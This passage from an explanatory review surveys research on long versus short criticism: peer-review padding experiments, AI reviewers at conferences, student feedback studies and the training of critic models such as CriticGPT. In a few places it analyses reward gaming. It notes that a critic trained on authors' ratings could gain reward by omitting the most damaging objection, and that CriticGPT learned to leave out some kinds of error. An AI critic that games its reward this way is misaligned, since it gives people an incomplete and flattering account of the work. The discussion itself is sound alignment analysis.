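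Measures of style may be weak indicators of a comment's usefulness. The 2017 study of 1,116 comments found that useful and non-useful ones did not differ significantly in readability or number of questions. Ahmed and Eisty (2025), in *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, tried 48 measures of a comment's text, including tone and toxicity, but predicted usefulness better from the words, using either a large language model or a simple method based on word frequencies. None of these studies varied the number of objections each author received, so they can't show whether a sixth objection makes the first one less welcome.

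### Objections missing from the record

A comment record contains only what reviewers chose to write. Newman and colleagues' survey suggests that many reviewers withhold smaller objections, so a count of comments would miss those objections.

Bugs found later reveal some omissions. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined bugs that reviewers at Mozilla had missed. According to Ahmed and Eisty's summary, reviewers missed bugs in 54% of the changes. Missed bugs were more common when a change touched many files, and less common when the reviewer had more experience with the project. This approach finds only faults that caused enough trouble for somebody to report them, which a vague function name rarely does. It also can't distinguish a reviewer who overlooked a fault from one who saw it and decided not to mention it.

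The interviews are also limited because authors were judging criticism of their own work. Bosu and colleagues treated the author's rating as the "ground truth", which is reasonable for measuring whether a comment helped the author. But an author who wrongly believes that a comment is mistaken will record it as a false alarm. Programmers at Google similarly complained about the text-formatting check that was right every time. The colleagues who would later maintain the code did not rate the comments, though they stood to gain the most from clearer names and better documentation.

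Interviews and comment records can show which comments authors were glad to receive and which ones they acted on. A researcher would have to show both critiques to the person who wrote `n_lists` to find out whether that person would have welcomed the five objections missing from the short one.

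## Experiments and text studies on the length of peer reviews

A similar experiment on reviews of scientific papers used outside raters instead of authors, and padding instead of extra objections. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took one review of each of ten papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2022 conference and lengthened it by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They repeated headings from the review form, copied in the paper's abstract, restated the summary in other sections and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

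The raters were 458 volunteers who had reviewed or overseen other papers at the conference. Each saw a paper with either the original or the padded version of its review, chosen at random, and scored the review's quality from 1 to 7. Nobody told them the study was about length. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73.

Goldberg and colleagues also report a statistic called τ (tau), for which they paired every score for a padded review with every score for the original version of the same review. A pair counts as 1 if the padded version scored higher, 0.5 if the scores tied and 0 if it scored lower, and τ is the average over all pairs. Suppose two raters gave an original 3 and 4, and two others gave the padded version 4 and 5. The padded version scores higher in three of the four pairs and ties in the other, so τ = 3.5/4 = 0.875. If padding made no difference, τ would be about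 0.5. In the trial it was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.69.

Raters also said how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on a five-point scale.

| What raters judged | τ | Padded minus original, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.60 | 0.37 |
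| Supports its evaluations well | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 0.57 | 0.25 |

The largest effect was on coverage, the criterion closest to recall. Raters judged that the padded reviews covered more, although these reviews raised the same objections as the originals. This was somewhat justified if a rater took "required aspects" literally, because the padding added a sentence about an aspect such as soundness where the original had only a score, but the paper's authors would have learned nothing from that sentence.

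Padding the short critique of `n_lists` in this way would add an opening description of the function and a repeat of the point about the shared list, but none of the five nits. The trial therefore shows that raters can mistake length for quality, but not that they value exhaustive criticism. Testing that would take a third version, as long as the padded one but with true minor objections in place of the filler. The originals were also short, and raters might react differently to 500 words of filler added to a 1,000-word review. Even so, a reward model trained on scores like these would favour padding.

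### Ratings by area chairs and authors

Area chairs use reviews to decide on papers, so they have more reason than outside raters to judge a review by more than its length. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied area chairs' ratings of reviews at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They took papers whose authors would let reviewers make limited use of language models and randomly moved a tenth of them to a policy that banned it. Papers that stayed under the permissive policy received reviews about 7% longer. Area chairs rated these reviews 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, adjusted for how generous each chair was. Each extra 1,000 characters of average length was associated with a rating 0.20 points higher, and controlling for length halved the ratings gap between the policies.

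The researchers randomised the policy rather than the length of the reviews, so the longer reviews may have been better. Ratings did not differ in a second comparison, between reviewers of the same paper who worked under different policies. But those reviews differed in length by only 199 characters on average, so the expected gap in ratings was 0.04 points, too small for that comparison to detect.

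Editors also reward real objections. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which editors' ratings of reviews rose somewhat with the number of planted flaws the reviewer reported.

Authors should be good judges of reviews because they know their own work and have to act on the reviews, but they also care about the verdict. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance of a paper and another recommending its rejection. The reviews in each pair were similar in length and had received similar ratings from non-authors. In a conference abstract, Goldberg and colleagues report that authors gave the favourable reviews an average of 4.65 and the unfavourable ones 3.24. That gap is two and a half times the one that padding produced, and τ was 0.82. Authors even rated the favourable reviews about a point out of five higher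 for coverage.

Some of this may be fair, because authors can spot misreadings that outsiders miss, and reviews that recommend rejection may contain more of them. But it would take a lot of misreadings to account for 1.4 points. If developers trained a critic on authors' ratings, the critic could earn reward by leaving out the objection most damaging to the paper, which usually isn't tedious.

### Long reports at journals

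Studies of journal reviews have much larger samples, but they are not experiments. Severin, Strinzel and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness of peer reviews*, analysed 10,000 reports from 1,644 biomedical journals. They sorted the reports into ten groups by the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent articles. People labelled 2,000 sentences by topic, and a language model trained on those labels classified all 188,106 sentences.

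The median report had 185 words in the lowest-impact group of journals and 387 in the highest. Most of the extra text concerned methods, which rose from an average of 5.8 sentences to 12.3. Presentation and reporting, where one would expect to find most of the nits, fell from 32.9% of sentences to 25.0%, but the number of such sentences rose from 4.5 to 5.9. So reviewers for the high-impact journals wrote more about small points as well as large ones.

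Severin and colleagues measured thoroughness by the topics reviewers wrote about. They did not check whether the objections were true or ask authors whether the reports had helped. They call impact factor a bad predictor of the quality of any one review because lengths varied greatly within each group.

In a blog post about *On the peer review reports*, a study of 57,482 publications, Abdelghani Maddi reports that papers with longer reviews later received more citations once the reviews passed about 947 words. Reviews that long are unusual. Even in Severin and colleagues' top group, three quarters of reports had 672 words or fewer. Maddi argues that longer reports ask for more changes and that these changes improve the paper, but the study used length as a stand-in for the changes requested.

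Neither correlation shows that length did any good. An important paper may attract an engaged reviewer and many citations, and might have done just as well after a short report. A prestigious journal may find reviewers who take more trouble, and its papers may have more methods to discuss. From the lowest impact-factor group to the highest, the number of reviewers known to work in North America more than doubled and the number in Asia fell by more than half, so some of the short reports may also come from people writing in a second language. Maddi weighted the sample to match the wider literature by discipline, collaboration and access, which makes it more representative but doesn't rule out these other explanations. The sample also includes only published papers, so a long report that persuaded an editor to reject a bad paper would not count in favour of length.

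### AI feedback to reviewers at ICLR 2025

A trial at ICLR, a third machine-learning conference, changed real reviews before authors saw them. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews for private feedback from a system of language models. The system prompted reviewers to make vague comments more specific, pointed them to parts of the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new objections. One model removed superficial or nitpicky feedback, because the researchers didn't want to overwhelm or annoy reviewers.

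Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average. Only 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, and those reviews grew by 80 words. One reviewer who revised had complained that a paper paid little attention to visual tasks other than classification. The revised comment made the same objection but gave the authors something specific to answer by adding two questions, copied word for word from the feedback, about how the method might be adapted to such tasks.

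Two outside raters, both AI researchers, then compared 100 of the revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. They saw only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the feedback, and length may have partly influenced their preference. Goldberg and colleagues warn that length bias can distort studies of language models in peer review, and cite this trial as one example.

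Authors wrote 6% longer replies to reviewers selected for feedback. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement. They may be right, but a more specific review also gives authors more to answer.

The reviewers in this study received an average of three or four suggestions for improving their own reviews. Those who revised their reviews adopted 69% of the suggestions, and a larger share when they received fewer. This fits the idea that long lists of criticisms tire people, but the researchers didn't assign the number of suggestions at random. A reviewer who received ten had probably written a careless review, and may have been just as careless about revising it.

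### Authors who received AI reviews

Authors have mostly welcomed AI criticism of their papers. In an early survey by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, 57.4% of researchers found GPT-4's feedback helpful or very helpful. Participants expected it to help authors more than reviewers or area chairs.

A much larger pilot gave some support to that expectation. The organisers of AAAI-26, an artificial-intelligence conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.48 points higher than human reviews for thoroughness and 0.67 higher for identifying technical errors. Respondents also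 rated them 0.38 points more likely to overemphasise minor issues. In written comments, nitpicking and excessive length were among the five most common complaints about the pilot.

Authors consistently rated the AI reviews more favourably than committee members did. Authors benefit from learning of faults they can fix before publication, while committee members have more to read about somebody else's paper. The lack of a score or recommendation may also have helped, since the AI reviews could not offend authors by recommending rejection. That can't be the whole explanation, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

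Biswas and colleagues say that tighter output limits would easily fix the length. But the system would then have to choose what to leave out, and respondents criticised its judgement about which issues mattered.

Authors are in an even more comfortable position with Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which gives them private feedback before submission. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of authors who had used the tool at STOC, a theory of computing conference, and at ICML.

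| Authors who said the tool's feedback | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Improved clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Led them to run new experiments | not reported | 31% |

Many of these authors called the feedback helpful despite a fair number of false alarms. They also appreciated small corrections, and nearly a third of those at ICML went to the trouble of running new experiments. An author who finds a mistake before the reviewers do has a strong reason to be grateful. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions and the two surveys drew 857 responses, so the authors who replied may have been the most grateful.

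Authors will read only so much. Jayaram and colleagues describe a simpler design than their own, in which a model reviews a paper ten times, lists ten possible issues each time, and has a 10% chance per attempt of finding a critical error. Someone would have to read about 100 issues to find one critical error. Their tool merges overlapping reports and checks them before the author sees any.

Committee members at AAAI complained about length, while area chairs at ICML rated longer reviews more highly. The amount of text may explain the difference. The average ICML review had roughly 3,600 characters, or about 600 words. AI reviews can be much longer, and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports an average of 1,341 words for an AI reviewer that followed a detailed format. Raters may take extra words as a sign of effort up to a point and resent them after that,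 particularly if they know that a machine wrote the review and that it took little effort.

### Counting objections instead of words

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) come closer to comparing short lists of objections with long ones. They split reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals into single objections, and 45 scientists judged whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. The human reviews averaged 8.8 objections, while the AI reviews, which were limited to five, averaged 4.2. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

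| Reviewer | Objections judged | Correct, significant and well supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 1,139 | 544 | 47.8% |
| Worst human reviewer | 833 | 244 | 29.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 259 | 58.6% |

(Where two scientists judged the same objection, it counts twice.)

The best human reviews contained 37% more objections than the worst ones. They were also more accurate, and that, rather than the number of objections, may be why the scientists preferred them. GPT-5.2 had the highest share of good objections, but the best human reviewers raised twice as many good ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2 to match or beat the best human on 48.6% of papers. That is close to an even split between a short, precise list and a longer one with more good objections. The AI reviews may still have been long, because each objection came with quotations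 and comments.

The scientists could also mark a correct objection as so minor that the reviewer should have left it out, and they did so for roughly one in ten of the AI reviewers' correct objections. When two scientists judged the same objection, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on how significant it was only 60% of the time. Agreement on significance was harder to reach because it had three levels and correctness had two, but the gap remained after correcting for chance. A critic that learns to leave out unimportant objections would therefore be learning from the less consistent judgement.

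*Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that very short reviews scored slightly lower when a Claude model rated the reasoning in reviews from 1 to 5. The shortest tenth, at most 495 characters or about 80 words, averaged 2.66, against 2.88 for the rest. The researchers caution that a short review is not necessarily a poor one, because some papers need little analysis. But the model tagged 59% of the shortest reviews with "checklist inflation", which means many of them did not go straight to the main fault. Long reviews can also consist largely of minor points. The model gave the same label to two reviews that each listed 40 weaknesses and 40 matching questions, mostly routine requests such as reporting standard deviations.

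The same model scored a set of AI-written reviews 0.65 points above human ones, and differences in length and conference accounted for 74% of that gap. To test its scoring with length held equal, the researchers had a related model write two reviews of about 250 words for each of 35 papers. One focused on a serious concern that the paper's authors could check, and the other on peripheral requests. The review with the serious concern scored higher for 33 of the 35 papers. However, the judge was not given the papers, so it could not mark down a serious objection for being false.

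## Studies of how many comments writers and students use

Researchers who study scientific reviewing often ask people to score reviews. In writing courses, researchers can also see how students responded to comments by comparing their first drafts with their revisions. Much of this work comes from Christian Schunn and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh, who use online systems called SWoRD and Peerceptiv. These systems send each draft anonymously to several classmates, who score it and comment on set aspects, such as the argument, the evidence and the grammar. The writer revises the draft and rates how helpful the comments were, so these helpfulness ratings come from the recipients of the comments rather than from outside raters.

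### Comments that writers act on

Nelson and Schunn (2009), in *The nature of feedback*, followed 24 essays from an undergraduate history course, each reviewed by about six classmates. They split the reviews into 1,073 separate points, about 45 per essay. They then set aside praise, summary and points they couldn't trace in the revision, which left 462 that named a problem or proposed a solution. Writers acted on about 54% of these. Mistaken comments probably account for little of the rest, because two experts agreed with over 92% of the comments they rated.

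Nelson and Schunn tested ten features of the comments, and only offering a solution made a clear difference. Writers acted on 58% of comments that offered one and 48% of those that didn't. Saying where the problem was, explaining it or softening it with a compliment made almost no difference. Writers were also 23 percentage points more likely to act if they understood the problem, but agreeing with the comment had no clear effect. The results on understanding and agreement rest on only about 150 comments, because many students had skipped the remarks the researchers used to judge both.

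A larger study, Wu and Schunn's *From feedback to revisions*, analysed comments on essays by 185 American high-school students. Understanding the problem and agreeing with it each multiplied the odds that a student would act on a comment by nearly four. (The odds are the chance that the student acts divided by the chance that they don't, so multiplying even odds by four raises the chance from 50% to 80%.) When a comment explained the problem, the odds were about 1.8 times as high. Students were less likely to follow advice that came with a "maybe" or "perhaps", so a reviewer who marks a doubtful objection as doubtful loses some influence.

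The results for explanations conflict. In the history course, explanations were associated with poorer understanding. Nelson and Schunn cite an earlier study in which long explanations from classmates hurt tenth-graders' revisions, and another in which a teacher's explanations, given in five-minute meetings, improved the writing of adult migrants. Students may explain things less clearly than teachers do. Cutting the explanation to shorten a comment will sometimes make the writer less likely to act on it and sometimes more likely.

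In *When peers agree, do students listen?*, Wu and Schunn looked at the effect of several readers making the same point. They studied 107 students at six high schools, with four classmates reviewing each essay. Writing experts judged whether following each comment would improve the essay. The results below come from 1,582 comments on larger matters such as argument, evidence and organisation. The last column converts each effect into the chance that the writer would act on a comment, if that chance were otherwise 50%.

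| Feature | Odds of acting multiplied by | Chance of acting, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One more reader makes the same point (counted up to three) | 2.14 | 68% |
| Following the comment would improve the essay | 1.68 | 63% |
| The comment gives an explanation | 1.51 | 60% |
| The comment states the problem outright | 1.45 | 59% |
| The comment contains one more spelling mistake | 0.86 | 46% |
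| The writer received one more comment in total | 1.05 (could be chance) | 51% |

Repetition had the largest effect of anything in the table, although it is usually the first thing an editor would cut from a long list. A complaint about the thesis is harder for a writer to dismiss as a matter of taste when three classmates make it than when one does. Merging the three complaints into one would save reading time but hide this agreement, unless the merged comment included the number of classmates who raised the point.

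Repetition also made students more likely to act on poor advice. Students acted on 143 poor comments whose topic had come up more than once. In 104 of these cases, the poor comment overlapped with a better one, so the student may have been following the better advice.

### The number of comments

The last row of the table partly supports thorough criticism. If writers are just as likely to act on each comment when the list is longer, a longer list leads to more changes in total. *From feedback to revisions* also found no clear effect of the number of comments once it accounted for draft quality. Weak drafts attract more criticism, and their writers have more reason to revise, so a simple count can make long lists look more persuasive than they are.

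Wu and Schunn describe a 2016 study by Patchan and colleagues in which writers who received more comments overall acted on a smaller share of them, while writers who received more critical comments acted on a larger share. Wu and Schunn suggest that too many comments may overload a writer, but that many criticisms may also convince the writer that the draft needs work. An earlier, unpublished pilot study by Nelson and Schunn found no link between memory load and revision.

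None of these researchers assigned the number of comments at random, and the lists were never very short. In both high-school studies, four classmates each had to comment on eight aspects of the essay, so each essay got at least 32 comments, including some praise, if everybody did the work. The studies therefore provide some evidence about the difference between 30 comments and 40, but very little about 30 versus one.

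The kind of comments a longer list adds also matters. *The Effects of Providing and Receiving Peer Feedback on Writing Performance* (Wu and Schunn, 2021) separated larger matters from spelling, grammar and word choice. The study again had 185 students from two high schools, probably the same students as in *From feedback to revisions*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

| For each additional comment a student received | Comments on larger matters | Comments on language |
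|---|---|---|
| Change in the number of comments acted on | +2% | +14% |
| Change in the number of revisions of that kind | no clear effect | +10% |

These figures show how much students changed, excluding those who changed nothing. Students received fewer comments on language than on larger matters, so one more comment in the language column was a bigger proportional increase. But extra comments on language went with more corrections to the language, while extra comments on larger matters did not go with more revisions that changed the essay's meaning, though they made a student more likely to make at least one. A student can fix a misspelt word in seconds, but may answer two complaints about the argument with the same rewrite.

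Some reviewers tried to save everyone time by combining small points into one comment. The researchers couldn't tell whether writers had acted on 12% of the comments that called for a change, because those comments were too vague. The vast majority of these were general remarks about language, such as that an essay had many grammatical problems. Such a comment is short and may well be true, but the writer still has to find every error.

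### Better drafts and better writers

Acting on a comment doesn't necessarily improve the essay. The experts in *When peers agree* judged that 35% of the comments on larger matters would raise an essay's score if the writer followed them, compared with 10% of the comments on language. More than 70% of the language comments would improve the essay, but not by enough to change its score. Fewer than 3% of all comments would make the essay worse, so a student who resented the long list would usually still be getting advice that was at least partly right.

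The scoring guide affects these figures. Most of its categories concerned larger matters than spelling, so correcting the spelling could raise the score only a little, even if it made the essay much more pleasant to read. Wu and Schunn also chose not to score reviewers on recall, partly because a reviewer who found 80% of an essay's problems might have missed the most important 20%.

A teacher may care more about the student's next essay than about the current one. Researchers call improvement in the essay under review "performance" and improvement in later work "learning", and one can occur without the other. A student who copies in a correction has a better draft, but may make the same mistake next week.

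The 2021 study measured learning by comparing students' first drafts of two essays, the second written after a week's interval. Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) for larger matters and a quarter for language. The study had no comparison group without peer review, so some of the gain may have come from ordinary practice.

Students who made more revisions improved more, whether or not a comment had prompted the revisions. Receiving more comments had no direct effect on improvement. Once Wu and Schunn accounted for the total number of revisions, the number of comments a student had acted on did not predict any further improvement. Comments did have an indirect benefit for language, because students who received more of them made more small revisions, and students who made more small revisions wrote better afterwards. This is some evidence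 that a list of minor criticisms can teach a beginner something, even if each one does little to improve the current essay.

Students also improved more on larger matters if they had written more comments on other people's essays. This too is a correlation, and keener students may both comment more and learn more. But Yang and Schunn (2026) cite a 2010 study by Li and colleagues in which giving feedback improved students' own work even after accounting for their initial ability, while receiving it did not have the same effect. In a classroom, a thorough critique also benefits the student who writes it. If a teacher asked reviewers to name only the main fault, recipients would have less to read, but reviewers would get less practice at finding faults.

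### What writers like, act on and benefit from

*Learning to improve the quality peer feedback through experience with peer feedback* (Zong, Schunn and Wang, 2020) reports helpfulness ratings from 360 undergraduates over six assignments. Writers rated the comments they received on a scale of 1 to 5, where 3 meant average helpfulness, and the mean rating was 4.4. Students evidently rated generously, which leaves little room to tell good comments from very good ones.

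Reviewers received higher ratings when a larger share of their comments ran over 50 words (correlation 0.29). Comments of under ten words were associated with slightly lower ratings (−0.09), and reviewers who wrote more comments received slightly higher ratings (0.10). Outside raters in the NeurIPS trial also favoured length, but the students here had to use the comments, so a preference for length isn't limited to people who don't have to act on the feedback.

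The students may have had good reason for it. In *From feedback to revisions*, longer comments were more likely to include an explanation, and writers understood them better. Zong and colleagues did not examine what the long comments contained. They recommend encouraging longer comments, but warn that a minimum word count might produce superficial text.

Length had much less to do with what writers changed. *From feedback to revisions* reports a correlation of only about 0.05 between a comment's length and whether the writer acted on it. When a comment gave advice, extra words slightly lowered the odds that the writer would follow it, with explanations and other features held constant. The ratings came from different students and describe a reviewer's comments as a group, so the two correlations aren't strictly comparable. But rewarding a critic for helpfulness ratings would encourage length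 more than rewarding it for changes to the draft.

Wu and Schunn describe a 2008 study by Van der Pol and colleagues in which writers were more likely to act on comments they considered important or agreed with, but no more likely to act on comments they considered useful. The researchers attributed this to compliments, which students found useful but which don't call for revision. In Wu and Schunn's own data, the odds that a writer acted on a criticism were about 5% lower for each additional comment of pure praise. Praise attached to a criticism made writers more likely to agree that there was a problem, but no more likely to fix it.

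A resolution rate counts the revisions that comments prompt, but it would miss a drop in the revisions that writers make on their own initiative. *The relationship between peer feedback features and revision sources* reports that both kinds of revision were associated with better writing. Writers who accepted more of their classmates' feedback made more revisions in response to it and fewer on their own. A long list of corrections could discourage writers from making their own revisions if it left them feeling that someone else had already found all the faults.

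In *Peer feedback content and sender’s competence level in academic writing revision tasks*, Strijbos, Narciss and Dünnebier (2010) divided 89 graduate students into a control group and four groups that received feedback on a text. The feedback was either concise and general or elaborate and specific, and it came from a peer described as either highly competent or not. Students considered the elaborate feedback from a competent peer more adequate, but it also upset them more. Students who received the concise feedback did better during the exercise. In a test afterwards, those who had received feedback from the less competent peer did better, perhaps because they had relied more on their own judgement.

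Students' opinions of the feedback did not correlate with how well they performed. Wu and Schunn point out that the task involved easily fixed surface errors that a researcher had put into the text. Opinions may matter more when writers have to rethink their own argument. The groups were also small, and the two kinds of feedback differed in specificity as well as length. Even so, a critic trained on these students' ratings would have learned to write the elaborate feedback, which helped the students less with the task.

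## Training experiments with critic models

OpenAI has trained a critic on ratings from experienced programmers instead of students. McAleese and colleagues built CriticGPT from the GPT-4 family of models to find faults in code that ChatGPT had written. It quotes one or more passages of the code and comments on each. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers, because they miss many problems. In one test, CriticGPT criticised answers that a first contractor had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When contractors reviewed those answers with the critique, they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating in only 6% of cases.

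### Planted bugs and the rating form

Contractors who overlook a bug can't mark a critique down for omitting it, so McAleese and colleagues paid them to insert bugs first. A contractor took code from a ChatGPT answer, added a subtle bug, and described it as if they had caught it in code review. In the paper's example, ChatGPT's version of `n_lists` correctly makes separate lists, and the contractor changes it to repeat one list. Contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered code and tried to insert bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts.

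The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own description of the bug. The form asked for scores from 1 to 7 on these points:

- whether the critique pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any clear and severe problems
- whether it contained at least one nitpick
- whether it contained at least one fake problem
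- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the other three

Contractors were instructed to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. "Comprehensive" meant covering every clear and severe problem. The short critique of `n_lists` meets that standard, and the five extra objections in the long one could only have lowered its rating. A contractor who preferred the short critique would have been following the instructions. The ratings therefore can't show whether programmers dislike nitpicks without being told to.

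The reward model used in the critic's reinforcement learning predicted only each critique's overall rank. That rank didn't show whether a critique was marked down for including a nitpick or for missing a security hole.

These contractors already knew about one serious fault when they compared the critiques. They also tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than other contractors did. The human critiques in the training data averaged 126 tokens (words or parts of words), and the model critiques of the same altered code averaged 310. Many comparisons must have been between the rater's own short description of one serious bug and longer lists written by models. That could have taught the reward model to favour short critiques even without the instruction about concision.

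Planting bugs made the ratings more consistent. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no known bug to refer to. They agreed much better on whether a critique had caught the planted bug than on whether it contained a nitpick or had missed something severe. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model. If so, a critic learns more reliably to find planted bugs than to judge which other objections are worth making.

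### Omissions after reinforcement learning

The finished system adds a search step to the trained critic. Contractors preferred its critiques to those of other contractors 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs, and more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs. The human reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique but made fewer comments than the system did. McAleese and colleagues rank the smaller number of comments first among the reasons the humans caught fewer bugs.

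Without the search step, the trained critic could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on code with natural bugs. The paper describes it as more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall. According to an appendix, the critic "learns to omit many types of error" that were rarer among the planted bugs. Among critiques sampled during the search, a median-length critique from the trained critic commented on about four passages, compared with six for one from ChatGPT.

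This is the most direct evidence from the experiment that preference training can make a critic leave things out, but it has a serious confound because the ordinary ChatGPT had trained on significantly more data with more computing power. For a closer comparison, McAleese and colleagues trained another model on a subset of ChatGPT's data, with a training time and settings more like CriticGPT's. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than this model on natural bugs, again without the search, so training on critiques increased coverage relative to a critic with similar resources.

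Neither comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) but then trained on different data. To find out what CriticGPT had unlearned, one would need to measure its recall on the same natural bugs just before and just after reinforcement learning.

The remark about rare errors is also weaker evidence than it first appears. An error may be rare among planted bugs because it is hard to plant, or because the AI critic catches it so easily that the contractor isn't satisfied with it. Neither reason involves tedium. A critic rewarded for finding certain kinds of bug will concentrate on those, even if raters would have welcomed reports of others. Developers could address that by planting a wider variety of bugs, but impatient raters would need a different remedy.

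Rarity and importance are probably somewhat related. The planted bugs were more severe on average than the natural ones, so the neglected types may have been milder. But contractors rated comprehensiveness based on clear and severe problems, so a critique that left out only nits would have kept its score. When they judged the trained critic less comprehensive than ChatGPT, they were reporting omissions they considered serious, which the instruction to avoid nits can't explain.

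### Searching for longer critiques

McAleese and colleagues recovered much of the lost coverage with a method called Force Sampling Beam Search. It uses the trained critic and the reward model as they are, without further training, and works as follows:

1. A program adds the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage of code and comment on it. The critic writes four different continuations.
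2. The reward model scores all four, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the ending from each of these two and adds the marker again, so that the critic has to begin another comment. Four continuations of each make eight new critiques.
4. The program keeps the best two again and repeats the process until it has completed four rounds. That makes 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
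5. From all 28, the program picks the critique with the highest total of:

reward model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose the reward model gives the short critique of `n_lists` an invented score of 2.0 and the long one 1.0, and that each objection comes with its own quotation. With no bonus, the short critique wins. With a bonus of 0.1 per quotation it still wins, by 2.1 to 1.6, but with a bonus of 0.3 the long one wins, by 2.8 to 2.3. They tie at 0.2, because the five extra objections lower the reward model's score by 1.0, an average of 0.2 each. The bonus thus sets how much the reward model's score can drop per extra objection before the short critique wins.

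The reward model still influences which comments appear. If two critiques have the same number of quotations, the program picks the one with the higher score, which should contain fewer nits and false alarms. The program also adds the bonus only when it makes the final choice, so a critique that opens with an unpopular nit may drop out in the second step. It remains among the 28 candidates, but the critic never extends it.

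Critiques averaged two, three, four or five quoted passages, depending on which of four bonus sizes was used, and most of the paper's results use the setting that averaged four. Larger bonuses made critiques more comprehensive but added nitpicks and false alarms. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. When they ran the same search with ordinary ChatGPT as the critic, its coverage improved but it never reached high precision.

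The search improved coverage of both planted and natural bugs. The trained critic could therefore raise at least some of the objections that it normally left out, which suggests that it had been suppressing them rather than failing to find them. Some of the gain could be luck, though, because a critic will find bugs in 28 attempts that it would usually miss in one.

In another part of the experiment, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. They often deleted comments after considering them, and seldom added any. The edited critiques contained fewer nits and false alarms than CriticGPT's own, and were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote unaided.

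### Preferred critiques and better revisions

Raters can prefer a critique that doesn't help them much. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors pairs of programs for difficult competition problems and asked which program was correct. In each pair, one program had passed its tests and the other had failed. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference, probably because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

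Yu and colleagues compared critics trained on preferences between critiques with critics trained on how often their critiques led to better revisions. A large Qwen model supplied the judgements for both kinds of training, in roughly equal numbers. The tasks covered dialogue, summaries, general questions, mathematics and code. In a separate test, GPT-4 then compared the revisions with the original answers. The scores below give the percentage of revisions that won, with ties counting as half a win.

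| Starting model | Before this training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on better revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 72.3 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 72.9 | 84.3 |
| Auto-J 13B | 69.7 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| UltraCM 13B | 63.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |

Training on preferred critiques helped Auto-J and UltraCM, which already specialised in evaluating answers. It did little or nothing for the two Llama 2 models and made Llama 3 worse. Results were similar on problems with known answers, so GPT-4's preferences can't explain them. After revising with critiques from the original Llama 3 critic, models got 58.1% of a set of school maths problems right. Critiques from the preference-trained version raised this to 60.8%, and critiques from the revision-trained version raised it to 71.0%. On a harder set, models scored 25.4% with the original critic,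 21.9% with the preference-trained version and 32.3% with the revision-trained version.

The two groups of critics also used different training algorithms. One learned from pairs of critiques and the other from numerical scores, which carry more information. That difference, rather than what the judge evaluated, may explain part of the gap.

Three doctoral students, rather than a judge model, then compared critiques of 200 answers and the revisions based on those critiques. They compared the revision-trained Llama 3 critic with each of three other critics. The rest of the comparisons were ties.

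| Rival critic | Students preferred the revision-trained critic's critique / the rival's | Students preferred the revision from its critique / from the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before this training | 48.0% / 17.0% | 49.0% / 26.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on preferred critiques | 38.0% / 29.5% | 47.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, a much larger model | 66.0% / 15.5% | 43.0% / 23.5% |

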